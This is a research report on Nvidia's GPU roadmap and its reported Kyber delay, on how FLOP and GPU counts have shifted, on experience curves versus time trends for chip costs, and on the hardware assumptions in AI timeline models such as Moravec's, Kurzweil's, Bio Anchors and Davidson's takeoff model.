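The plan for Rubin Ultra, due in the second half of 2027, has changed more. As announced in March 2025, each package would hold four large dies and a terabyte of memory, and perform 100 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 4-bit precision (VRLA Tech's *Blackwell vs Rubin*). A new rack called Kyber would connect 144 of these packages so closely that they could work almost as one machine.

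On 5 July 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber had been delayed by more than a year, to 2028, because one of its circuit boards was proving too hard to manufacture. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026), every link between GPUs in Kyber runs through this one rigid board, which is close to a square metre in area and has 78 layers. Signals degrade as layers are added. Wiring the same links by hand would take more than 20,000 cables.

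SemiAnalysis also said that Nvidia had cancelled its stopgap, two of the older racks bolted back to back, because its largest customers didn't want to run two cabinets as one unit. A third design, linking eight racks with optical connections, was likely to be late or scarce. A few days earlier, reports had said that Nvidia was cutting Rubin Ultra from four compute dies to two because of manufacturing concerns.

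If these reports are right, Rubin Ultra can arrive on time in 2027 but fall far short of the plan. The largest closely connected group would have 72 packages of two dies instead of 144 of four, which is a quarter of the silicon and roughly a quarter of the FLOP/s. Memory might also shrink, since Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* mentions test versions with as little as 192 GB.

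Nvidia responded to the Kyber report with "Our roadmap is intact." Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA Quashes Rubin & Kyber Rack Delay Rumors*, took this as a denial. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* was more careful, pointing out that Nvidia had neither confirmed nor denied the delay, and that a roadmap can keep all its products while their dates change. Huang told reporters in Japan that reports of delays to Rubin itself were untrue, which the August shipments confirmed, but he did not address Kyber.

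As of early December 2026, Rubin is shipping in volume. Huang resigned in November, and the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in Nvidia's quarterly results that "our roadmap is on track". Kerravala gives the current dates as 2027 for Rubin Ultra and 2028 for Feynman, the next generation. These dates are for chips, so they could still hold if a Kyber rack arrived in 2028. SemiAnalysis's report remains the best public evidence on Kyber, and Nvidia has not announced a date that contradicts it.

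When Nvidia announced Feynman in March 2025 for release in 2028, it gave no speed or price and described the memory only as "next-gen", so there is little to check except the year. The roadmap then paired Feynman with Vera, the CPU that Rubin uses, but VRLA Tech now lists a new CPU called Rosa. SemiAnalysis does not expect fully production-ready optical links inside Nvidia's GPU switches before Feynman, so the 2028 systems may depend on another technology that is new to mass production.

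### Changes of unit

Nvidia's largest advertised speed has risen 400-fold since Volta, but much of the rise comes from changing what it counts as an operation. Halving the number of bits per number lets roughly the same circuits do about twice as many operations. "Sparse" figures also count the multiplications by zero that the chip skips, while "dense" figures count only the operations it performs. On the A100, the first Nvidia GPU with this feature, two of every four parameters must be zero to get the full doubling in speed, and few AI models meet that condition.

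| GPU | Largest advertised speed (10^12 FLOP/s) | Format of that figure | Dense 16-bit speed (10^12 FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100, 2017 | 125 | 16-bit, dense | 125 |
| A100, 2020 | 624 | 16-bit, sparse | 312 |
| H100, 2022 | 3,958 | 8-bit, sparse | 989 |
| Blackwell in the GB200, 2024 | 20,000 | 4-bit, sparse | 2,500 |
| Rubin, 2026 | 50,000 | 4-bit, sparse | 4,000 |

Advertised speed doubled about once a year, but speed in dense 16-bit arithmetic rose 32-fold in nine years, doubling every 1.8 years. The last two GPUs also have two large dies per package, while the others have one. Per die, 16-bit speed rose 16-fold, doubling every 2.25 years. Smaller number formats do help when a model can use them, and developers have moved much of their work from 16 bits to 8 and some of it to 4. But formats can't keep shrinking for long, because few bits are left to remove.

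When it launched Rubin in January 2026, Nvidia promised that the chip would run AI models five times as fast as the Blackwell GPU in the GB200 and train them 3.5 times as fast, according to Tom's Hardware. Both ratios imply a Blackwell baseline of 10 × 10^15 FLOP/s, its dense 4-bit speed. Footnotes in Nvidia's table show that Rubin's 35 × 10^15 FLOP/s for training is also dense, but its 50 × 10^15 for running models is sparse, so the fivefold claim compares a sparse speed with a dense one.

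| Format | Blackwell (10^15 FLOP/s) | Rubin (10^15 FLOP/s) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline: 4-bit, dense against sparse | 10 | 50 | 5.0 |
| 4-bit, both sparse | 20 | 50 | 2.5 |
| 4-bit, both dense | 10 | 35 | 3.5 |
| 8-bit, both dense | 5 | 17.5 | 3.5 |
| 16-bit, both dense | 2.5 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 64-bit | 0.040 | 0.033 | 0.8 |

For training at 4 or 8 bits, Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell in constant units. At 16 bits it is 1.6 times as fast, and it is slower than Blackwell at the 64-bit arithmetic used in most scientific supercomputing. The sparse comparison is the least reliable because the two chips evidently handle zeros differently. Blackwell's sparse speed is twice its dense speed, while Rubin's is 1.4 times its dense speed.

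Wccftech ran the most extreme headline, which said Rubin delivered 40 million times more compute in ten years. Nvidia's leading GPU of 2016, the P100, peaked at 21 × 10^12 FLOP/s at 16 bits, so one package has become about 190 times as fast in that format. The remaining factor of roughly 200,000 can only come from counting bigger systems, lower-precision number formats and other improvements.

Nvidia has also changed how it counts GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* explains that in March 2025 the company said it would count dies instead of packages from Rubin onwards. A rack with 72 packages therefore became the "NVL144". By January 2026 Nvidia was counting packages again, and the same rack was the NVL72. Kyber, which had been the NVL576 for its 576 dies, became the NVL144 for its 144 packages, and "NVL576" came to mean eight of the 72-package racks joined together.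 Anyone who scored the 2025 roadmap by product name would conclude that the "NVL144" due in 2026 had slipped to 2028, even though the machine it described shipped on time.

### The missing price

Nvidia publishes no list price for its data-centre GPUs. Its closest equivalent to a price forecast is the claim that Rubin produces text at a tenth of Blackwell's cost per token. That figure depends on the hardware, the software, one chosen AI model and an assumed response speed, and Nvidia marks it as subject to change. According to TecStudio, an Nvidia representative claimed in October 30 times as many tokens per dollar, compared with a newer version of Blackwell. Neither ratio can be converted into FLOP per dollar.

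Outside estimates suggest a much smaller gain. According to Wccftech, the investment firm Bernstein put the price of a Rubin rack at $9.1 million, partly because HBM4 had tripled in price to $53 per gigabyte. At that price, the memory on the rack's GPUs costs about $1.1 million. A GB200 rack sold for about $3 million. If both rack prices are right, the price has tripled, so a 3.5-fold gain in training speed gives only about 15% more FLOP/s per dollar. At 16 bits, price-performance would have fallen by almost half. Actual contract prices are private and may be well below Bernstein's estimate, but a forecaster can't treat the speed-up as a fall in the price of computing.

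### Are vendors better forecasters than the industry as a whole?

Vendors' misses look small compared with EUV's ten-year delay, mostly because vendors were forecasting less far ahead. When Huang gave Blackwell's dates in May 2024, the ramp was about three months away, and it came about three months late. Relative to how far ahead the forecast was made, that is little better than the EUV forecasts of 2005. Intel forecast its 10 nm date three years ahead and missed it by four years. Rubin, however, came in the year Nvidia had named two years earlier.

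A vendor also knows more when it announces a date. Nvidia's GPUs use manufacturing processes that TSMC has already developed, and working samples exist months before the promised shipments. The misses came when a product needed something that nobody had yet made in volume: Intel's 2.7-fold increase in density, the bridges in Blackwell's package, and Kyber's circuit board. EUV had the same problem with its light source.

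Vendors can also meet a date by changing the product. If Rubin Ultra ships in 2027 with two dies in the old rack, Nvidia will still have met its date. An industry roadmap's target, such as a half-pitch of 22 nm, is harder to redefine. Canceled products, like Intel 20A or Nvidia's back-to-back rack, tend to disappear from the next roadmap without anyone counting them as late.

Vendors' long-range forecasts have missed by as much as anyone's. Intel's 10 GHz processor and HP's memristor memory never arrived, and Intel's zettascale goal for 2027 is out of reach on 64-bit arithmetic. By contrast, the ITRS forecast the 2016 half-pitch 15 years ahead, and TSMC reached it a year late. So the record doesn't show that companies forecast better than committees. Short horizons and proven technology explain most of the vendors' advantage. Nvidia, for example, gives no public dates for new generations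 after 2028.

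## Does cost fall with time or with cumulative production?

Vendors' roadmaps cover only a few years, so longer-range forecasts of computing prices have to extrapolate from past data, usually with a time trend or an experience curve. In a time trend, cost falls at the same rate however much manufacturers produce, while in an experience curve, cost falls faster when output grows faster. The two methods give nearly the same forecast for most technologies, but they can differ widely for AI chips because production has grown so fast.

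### The two laws and why they usually agree

The time trend, or generalised Moore's law, is cost = A × e^(−mt), where t is time in years, A is the starting cost and m is the rate of decline. The experience curve, or Wright's law, is cost = B × x^(−w), where x is cumulative production, B is the cost of the first unit and w sets how fast cost falls. Theodore Wright proposed it for aircraft in 1936. Doubling x multiplies cost by 2^(−w), so the saving per doubling, called the learning rate, is 1 − 2^(−w). A learning rate of 20% corresponds to a w of 0.32.

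In 1979 Devendra Sahal pointed out that the two laws coincide when production grows exponentially. If cumulative production is x = C × e^(gt), substituting it into the experience curve gives

cost = B × C^(−w) × e^(−wgt)

This is a time trend with m = wg. As long as g stays constant, both laws fit the data equally well, so nobody can tell from the data which one is right.

They separate when growth changes. The table applies a 20% learning rate to three rates of growth.

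| Yearly growth in cumulative production | Yearly fall in cost | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 12% | 5.3 years |
| 2.5-fold | 26% | 2.3 years |
| 3.3-fold | 32% | 1.8 years |

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1). Suppose a product had followed the first row for decades and then entered a boom like this one. A time trend fitted to its history would predict a 48% fall in cost over the next five years, while the experience curve would predict an 85% fall. The cost predicted by the time trend would be 3.6 times the cost predicted by the experience curve.

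### What hindcasting found

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested the two laws on 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy equipment and computer hardware, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. For each past year, they fitted a formula to the data up to that year and compared its forecasts with what happened later, a method called hindcasting. They also tested four other formulas, including one in which cost depends on current yearly output rather than cumulative output.

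The experience curve made the best forecasts, followed closely by the time trend. The gap between them was widest at long horizons, where it was borderline statistically significant. The formula based on yearly output did worst at short horizons. A formula that combined time with cumulative production fitted the past well but forecast so badly that the team dropped it, which suggests that the data can't separate the two effects.

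Nagy and colleagues report that error typically grows by 2.5% a year, but this figure is for the square root of the logarithmic error, so it greatly understates how far off a cost forecast can be. For example, using data up to 2009, they predicted that solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two either way, and 2 cents in 2030, with an expected error of a factor of about five.

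Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. The hindcasts also gave the experience curve an advantage by using the actual later production figures. Someone forecasting the cost in 2035 has to forecast production up to 2035 too.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, repeated the comparison for 51 technologies, using yearly changes in cost instead of cost levels. The experience curve again did only slightly better. Forecasts from the two laws usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. The table, based on their estimates, shows how well Sahal's result holds. If it were exact, w would equal m / g.

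| Series | Yearly fall in cost | Yearly growth in cumulative production | w | m / g | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 1.8-fold | 0.85 | 0.86 | 44% |
| DRAM | 36% | 1.9-fold | 0.68 | 0.70 | 38% |
| Hard disks | 45% | 1.8-fold | 0.91 | 0.98 | 47% |
| Solar panels | 11% | 1.4-fold | 0.38 | 0.38 | 23% |
| Laser diodes | 25% | 2.3-fold | 0.27 | 0.36 | 17% |

The match is worst for laser diodes, whose production grew very unevenly. Such cases are rare because cumulative production smooths out good and bad years, and a slump in sales can only slow its growth.

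### How wide should the range be?

Neither formula shows how far off a forecast could be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out the likely error for the time trend by treating cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of cost falls by m on average, plus or minus a random shock with standard deviation K. The shocks accumulate, so a year of unusually slow decline raises the expected cost in every later year, whereas forecasting from a fitted trend line assumes that cost will return to the line.

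If a forecaster estimates m from n past yearly changes and looks h years ahead, the variance of the error in log cost is

K² × (h + h²/n)

The h term comes from future shocks, and the h²/n term comes from estimating m with limited data. The second term is larger when the forecast horizon is longer than the history. For a forecast ten years ahead, h + h²/n is 12.7 with 37 past changes and 30 with five, so the shorter history makes the typical error about 1.5 times as large.

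Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies and more than 6,000 hindcasts. The actual squared errors were about twice what the formula predicts, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. They therefore let a fraction θ of each year's shock carry over into the next year's change, which makes the variance

K² × [(1 + 2(n − 1)θ/n + θ²) × (h + h²/n) − 2θ] / (1 + θ²)

With θ = 0.63, the predicted errors matched the actual ones at horizons of up to 20 years.

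Their transistor series has 37 yearly changes, with an m of 0.50 and a K of 0.24. Over ten years, the central forecast is therefore that cost falls by a factor of e^5, or about 150. Carry-over raises the multiplier on K² from 12.7 to 22.9, so the standard deviation of the forecast error in log cost is 0.24 × √22.9 = 1.15. The 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations, or a factor of 9.5, on either side of the central forecast. For DRAM, m is 0.45 and K is 0.38.

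| Series | Central ten-year fall in cost | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 150-fold | 16-fold to 1,400-fold |
| DRAM | 90-fold | 2.5-fold to 3,200-fold |

These ranges are very wide for two of the best-documented trends in technology. Farmer and Lafond also found that faster-improving technologies have larger shocks, so computing is harder to forecast than most products.

Even the wide range for transistors may have been too optimistic. The data end in 2005, and Intel's figures show its cost per transistor falling about 16% a year from 2002 to 2012, or sixfold in ten years, which is below the bottom of the range. The comparison is rough, because the series tracks the average price of all transistors sold, while Intel's figures are one company's manufacturing costs. But a random walk fitted to decades of smooth progress doesn't account for physical limits, and voltage scaling was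 ending around 2005. Farmer and Lafond accept that trends sometimes break, but argue that breaks are too rare to ruin forecasts on average. A break could still ruin the forecast for a single technology.

Lafond and colleagues derived the matching formula for experience curves. If production grew steadily in the past and will grow steadily in the future, perhaps at a different rate, the variance is

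σ² × (h + (h²/n) × (g_future / g_past)²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the shocks that production doesn't explain. If the two growth rates are equal, this is the same as the time-trend formula. In a boom the last term grows quickly. Going from 1.5-fold to 3.3-fold growth multiplies it by almost nine. With 20 years of data and a five-year horizon, the typical error rises by about 60%. An experience curve therefore predicts faster progress in a boom, but with less certainty, because a small error in w now applies to many more doublings.

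### Learning rates for chips

Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, studied seven generations of DRAM chips made between 1974 and 1992 and found an average learning rate of 20%. Firms learned about three times as much from each additional chip they made as from one made by a competitor.

*Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024, revised February 2026) estimates a learning rate of about 22% for factories that make chips for other companies. It uses 17,089 survey responses from 2004 to 2019, in which chip designers reported what they paid per wafer. In its model, a manufacturer's experience includes its own output from a given process, plus part of its output from other processes and part of foreign manufacturers' output from the same process.

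Foreign production experience matters a great deal. For 90 nm wafers, prices in Taiwan and Japan started high and fell quickly, while Chinese manufacturers entered later at a much lower price that fell slowly. Goldberg and colleagues infer that the Chinese manufacturers began with knowledge gained elsewhere, through shared customers, equipment suppliers and hired engineers. Looking only at each country's own output would wrongly suggest that those manufacturers had learned little. The researchers can't rule out that Chinese subsidies held down the early prices, but latecomers in several other countries followed the same pattern in the next generation.

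These rates of 20% and 22% are about half the 38% and 44% in the table for DRAM and transistors because they measure different costs. Irwin and Klenow followed the cost of a chip within one generation, and Goldberg and colleagues followed the cost of a wafer made with one process. The higher rates are for the cost per bit of memory or per transistor over many generations, so they include the gain from fitting more bits or transistors onto each wafer.

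Whether cost falls with time or with cumulative production affects how much a boom in AI chips can lower costs. Higher output gives engineers more wafers to learn from, which helps them raise the yield of an existing process. It is less clear that higher output makes the next process arrive sooner, because that depends on inventions such as the EUV light source, which took many years longer than planned even though the whole industry wanted it. A boom does bring in money for such research, so it probably has some effect.

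### Chips, dollars or FLOP?

Whether AI hardware costs have risen or fallen depends on the unit. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's flagship AI chip cost $5,700 in 2016 (the P100) and $34,000 in 2022 (the H100), but the H100 did 17 times as much computation per dollar. The cost per chip therefore rose sixfold as experience accumulated, while the cost per operation fell by 94%. Part of the 17-fold gain appears to come from a change of number format, because at 16 bits the gain is only about eightfold.

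The measured rate also depends on which operations a study counts. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) discusses a study that found the price of GPU computing fell about 24% a year. That study counted only 32-bit arithmetic and left out tensor cores, the circuits that perform most of the computation in neural networks.

Counting production in FLOP/s creates a more serious problem, because design progress then both lowers the price per FLOP/s and raises measured production. Suppose a factory makes the same number of chips every year at the same price, and its designers make each year's chips 50% faster. The price per FLOP/s falls by a factor of 1.5 a year, and cumulative production in FLOP/s soon grows by a factor of 1.5 a year too. An experience curve fitted to this data has a w of 1 and a learning rate of 50%, although the factory never made more chips per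 year. The same effect probably explains part of the high learning rates for transistors and bits.

Epoch AI's *chip performance per dollar* gives quarterly sales from 2023 to 2025. These figures imply that cumulative computing power sold rose about 3.5-fold during 2025, while cumulative spending rose 2.2-fold. At a 20% learning rate, cost would fall 33% in a year if production is measured by computing power, and 23% if it is measured by spending.

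Researchers fitting experience curves rarely have production figures back to the first unit, so they have to estimate the missing years. AI chips avoid this problem because production is growing so fast that the Epoch AI sales database would capture most of the chips ever made even if it covered only the last two years.

### Does production cause the fall in cost?

An experience curve describes a correlation between cumulative production and cost. A forecaster who uses it to predict the effect of a production boom assumes that production causes costs to fall, which Lafond and colleagues stress nobody has established. Their fitted curve for milk in the United States shows an 83% improvement per doubling of cumulative production. The figure is so large because cumulative production grows less than 1% a year. A doubling therefore takes about a century, and other changes over that time could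 account for some of the improvement.

Causation can also run the other way, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Suppose research alone cuts the cost of a chip by 12% a year, each 1% fall in price raises sales by about 2%, and economic growth adds another 10% a year. Sales then grow about 42% a year. An analyst would find a learning rate of 22%, close to the measured rates for chips, even though none of the cost reduction came from production experience.

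*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) argues that a technology's rate of progress depends largely on its structure. A design improves slowly if changing one component disrupts many others, or if performance gains little from changes in size. In that model, putting more effort into a field, as happens in a boom, hardly changes its rate of progress.

Studies of chip factories support a middle position. In *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Hatch and Mowery (1998) found that learning came from deliberate work to raise yields and cut costs, not automatically from higher volume. Some of the knowledge was specific to the factory where engineers had developed the process, and was lost when they moved the process elsewhere. If learning depends on such deliberate work, production helps mainly by giving companies the data and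 money to do it. A company that expands output by building new factories quickly may learn less per wafer than the curve predicts.

### Prices include margins

Most studies use prices because manufacturers keep their costs secret, so any change in profit margin looks like a change in the pace of learning. If a company's gross margin rises from 50% to 75%, its price doubles relative to its cost. If each doubling of cumulative production cuts cost by 20%, that hides the savings from about three doublings, or almost two years of progress when production grows 3.3-fold a year.

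The bias can go either way. New competitors push margins down, which makes learning look faster than it is. A manufacturer may also sell cheaply at first to build volume and experience, which makes learning look slower. Goldberg and colleagues account for both effects when they estimate learning, and their result holds under several assumptions about how firms compete. No comparable study exists for AI chips. Epoch AI uses selling prices for Nvidia's chips but something closer to manufacturing cost for Google's and Amazon's, which those companies have built mainly for their own data centres. A shift in spending from Nvidia's chips to Google's would therefore raise measured performance per dollar even if no manufacturer had learned to make chips more cheaply.

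### What the AI boom shows so far

In Epoch AI's series, performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023 after inflation, so the price of computing has fallen 33% a year. Combined with 3.3-fold annual growth in capacity, that implies a learning rate of 21%. The similarity to the 20% that Irwin and Klenow measured three decades ago is weak support for Wright's law, because their figure was for a chip within one generation and this one is for an operation on constantly changing chips. The 44% rate for transistors is a closer comparison, and at that rate the price would have fallen 64% a year.

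A better test is whether progress sped up when production did. Between the P100 and the H100, 16-bit price-performance rose about 41% a year. Since 2023, Epoch AI's measure, which adjusts for number format, has risen 45% a year, not adjusted for inflation. Progress therefore sped up little during an enormous production boom, as a time trend would predict. Margins complicate this result too. Nvidia's company-wide gross margin rose from 57% in the financial year that ended in January 2023 to 75% two years later, enough to raise prices by 70% relative to costs. Manufacturing costs per operation may therefore have fallen much faster than prices, as Wright's law would predict, so the evidence so far doesn't settle the question.

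The next few years may provide a clearer test, because sales growth is already slowing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If growth in cumulative production also slows to 2.5-fold a year, a 20% learning rate implies that cost will fall 26% a year instead of 32%. Detecting that difference would take years of data, because prices jump so much when a new generation arrives.

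A plateau in yearly sales would have a more visible effect. Suppose cumulative production has been growing 3.3-fold a year and yearly sales then stop growing. With a 20% learning rate, cost falls 16% in the first year of the plateau, 10% in the second and only 3% in the tenth, roughly halving over the ten years. A forecaster who assumed that cost would keep falling 32% a year, as it did during the boom, would predict a 98% fall and underestimate the final cost by a factor of 24.

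## What do AI timeline models assume about hardware?

AI timeline models forecast when AI will reach some level of ability, such as doing all the mental work that people do. Most of them estimate how much computation such an AI needs, project how much somebody will be able to afford in each future year, and find the year when the affordable amount reaches the required amount. Epoch AI explains that treating computation as the key bottleneck lets forecasters work with something measurable, the FLOP. The oldest models extended the trend in the price of computation. Later ones made the price depend on research spending, and some of the newest forecast how many chips factories can make instead of forecasting a price.

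### When will $1,000 buy a brain?

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye. He calculated that the retina detects edges and motion at a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so a computer must run a billion instructions a second to match the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated its power at 10^14 instructions a second. As a check, Moravec noted that the chess computer Deep Blue had about a thirtieth of that power when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The two results agree if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but nobody has measured that fraction.

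In Moravec's price chart of 150 computers built since 1900, the doubling time of computing per dollar fell from two years after the Second World War to 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s. A personal computer of 1997 ran about 100 million instructions a second, a millionth of his estimate for the brain. Closing that gap takes 20 doublings, which would take until 2017 at 12 months each or 2027 at 18 months. Moravec forecast that machines costing about $1,000 would match the brain in the 2020s. He chose a low price because nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of real people were available.

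Moravec's dates for human-level AI had already moved several times. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls thinking in 1974 that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build a powerful enough computer in about ten years. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he estimated the brain's computing power at 10^13 operations a second and expected a $10,000 computer to reach that by 2020 or 2030. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998) gives the forecast in *Mind Children* as humanlike performance in 40 years, or by 2028. In his next book, *Robot*, he again allowed 40 years, this time on a $1,000 machine, which moved the date to 2038. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) lists his 1988 prediction as 2010, apparently because in *Mind Children* he expected a $10 million supercomputer to have enough power by then.

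Ray Kurzweil started from the connections between neurons. Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. The result is 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure. He still expected $1,000 to buy that much around 2023, because he assumed that the growth rate would itself keep growing. His formula for calculations per second per $1,000 is

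10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

This implies a doubling time of 1.2 years in 2001 and 0.9 years by 2023. He also assumed that hardware built for neural networks would do each calculation for at most a hundredth of the usual cost, which brought the date forward by about six years. The appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, halves his estimate for the brain but keeps the 2023 date.

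AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs how Kurzweil derived his AI dates from his hardware forecasts. He expected brain research to supply the software soon after the hardware arrived, so that a computer could pass for human in conversation by 2029. His "singularity", in about 2045, is the point when one year's output of computers has a billion times the power of all human brains. AI Impacts objects that it is unclear why the much smaller multiples he forecast for the 2030s wouldn't already transform society.

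Nvidia began selling the RTX 5080, a consumer graphics card, in January 2025 at a list price of $999. Moravec's 10^14 instructions a second equal about 4.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, by a conversion that Grace (2015) uses.

| Number format | RTX 5080 peak speed (10^12 FLOP/s) | Compared with Moravec's target | Compared with Kurzweil's 2001 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 56 | 1.3 times as fast | 1/355 |
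| 16-bit, dense | 225 | 5 times as fast | 1/89 |
| 4-bit, sparse | 1,801 | 41 times as fast | 1/11 |

Moravec's hardware forecast came true in the decade he named. By 2016, Nvidia's P100 had met the target he set in 1988, at a price of $5,700. Kurzweil's forecast missed badly, even counting the 4-bit operations that only neural networks can use. Adjusting his $1,000 for inflation since 2001 would less than double the computing performance it buys. If performance per dollar keeps growing 45% a year, the pace since 2023, his target will be met between about 2031 and 2037, or 8 to 14 years late.

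Data-centre chips lead to the same conclusion. At Bernstein's estimated rack price, Nvidia's Rubin gives about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per $1,000 in its fastest number format. Kurzweil now quotes a similar figure in Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*: half a trillion calculations per second per dollar, or 5 × 10^14 per $1,000. He gave 135 billion per dollar in an interview with Science Friday, but both sources also quote him as citing a 75-quadrillion-fold rise since 1939, which fits only the higher figure.

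Neither Moravec's nor Kurzweil's date for human-level AI has arrived yet. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* credits their method with a surprisingly good record, and Kurzweil's AI date may well hold up better than his hardware date, because AI progress did not depend on a $1,000 computer matching the human brain. Companies have trained models on billions of dollars' worth of chips and spread the cost over millions of users. Moravec partly anticipated this, as he expected large computers at the factory to do the training and cheap robots to run copies of the result.

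Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, describes AI researchers using $10 million computers in the mid-1960s and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. Their budgets per machine shrank as fast as computing got cheaper, so the power available to an AI program stayed at about a million instructions per second for 30 years. A forecast based on price alone would have missed both that stall and the recent boom.

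### Bio Anchors as a calculation

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) added spending and algorithmic progress to the calculation. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. Cotra also asked how much computation it would take to train such an AI, which is far more than it takes to run one.

On Cotra's central estimate, the AI uses 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times as much as the brain, and has 3 × 10^14 parameters. It needs about 10^13 attempts at a task to learn it. The computation needed for each attempt depends on how long the AI has to work before it gets useful feedback. With 2020 algorithms, training needs about 10^30 FLOP if that takes one second, and more than two million times as much if it takes a month. Karnofsky reports in *Forecasting transformative AI* that technical reviewers found this part of the model the most contentious.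 Cotra gave weight to six hypotheses in all, including one in which training takes as much computation as a single human lifetime and one in which it takes as much as all of animal evolution, about 10^41 FLOP.

The other three inputs determine how much computation is available. The table simplifies Cotra's curves by leaving out their gradual levelling-off. In it, the price of computing halves every 2.5 years, and spending on the largest training run doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of US GDP. Better algorithms halve the computation needed every 2.5 years, the middle of her range of two to three.

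| | 2025 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10^17 | 2.6 × 10^19 | 4.1 × 10^20 |
| Spending on the largest run | $1 billion | $180 billion | $510 billion |
| Gain from algorithms since 2020 | 4 times | 256 times | 4,096 times |
| Effective compute (FLOP) | 1.6 × 10^27 | 1.2 × 10^33 | 8.6 × 10^35 |

If the AI needs about 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, Bio Anchors forecasts its arrival in 2050, according to a later report from the foundation Open Philanthropy. The simplified version gives the same date. About a third of the growth between 2025 and 2050, measured in doublings, comes from cheaper hardware. Across all hypotheses, Cotra's median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. Karnofsky puts the overall probability at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

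Bio Anchors assumes that hardware price-performance doubles at a fixed interval, up to a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP per dollar. *Transformative AI and Compute* lists the sources Cotra thought could produce a 144-fold gain over about 20 years. Better transistors would contribute a factor of only three, chips designed for deep learning a factor of six, and cheaper production and sale a factor of eight once designs change more slowly. The total is somewhat short of the 256-fold gain that a doubling time of 2.5 years gives over 20 years. Cotra acknowledged that the hardware forecast was probably the least informed part of the model, and *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* notes that she spent relatively little time on it.

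### Hardware as a result of research

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, which Open Philanthropy published, tries to explain the doubling time instead of assuming it. Performance per dollar depends on everything the world has spent on hardware research so far:

FLOP per dollar = A × (cumulative research spending)^r

Davidson fitted historical data to a formula in which FLOP per dollar equals a constant times cumulative research spending raised to the power r, the return to research. He got an r of about 5, so each doubling of cumulative spending gives about five doublings of FLOP per dollar, or roughly a 32-fold gain. The formula has the same form as Wright's law, but with cumulative research spending in place of cumulative production.

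The growth rate of FLOP per dollar is then r times the growth rate of cumulative spending. Cumulative spending has recently grown about 5% a year, which implies 25% growth in FLOP per dollar and a doubling time of about 2.8 years. Once AI can take over about 6% of the economy's mental work, Davidson expects investors to "wake up" and annual research budgets to start growing 17% a year. If cumulative spending also grew that fast, FLOP per dollar would double every 0.8 years. But decades of past research make up most of the cumulative total at first, so the total's growth rate takes about eight years to pass 10%.

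AI also does some of the research. If it takes over half of the tasks in chip research, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles the work done. AI can also do far more work on its tasks than people did, which could raise the total to as much as eight times the original. In general, automating a fraction x of the tasks multiplies research by between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)^3, depending on how much the remaining human tasks slow down the rest. Equipment also limits the speedup. Davidson's "wild guess" is that hardware research would go about 100 times as fast with unlimited AI researchers but no additional equipment.

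The doubling time is therefore an outcome of the model, and it changes sharply near the end.

| Years before AI can do all mental work | Median doubling time of FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 years |
| 5 | 2.7 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years |
| 1 | 0.3 years |

Hardware progress in Davidson's model is slightly slower than in Cotra's until shortly before the end. But with the same distribution of training requirements, his median date is 2043, compared with the 2053 he gives for Bio Anchors. In his central scenario, AI's contribution to research and economic growth brings the date forward by about six years, and faster growth in spending brings it forward by about two. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that computation and algorithms have both advanced faster than Davidson expected, and that updating his model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

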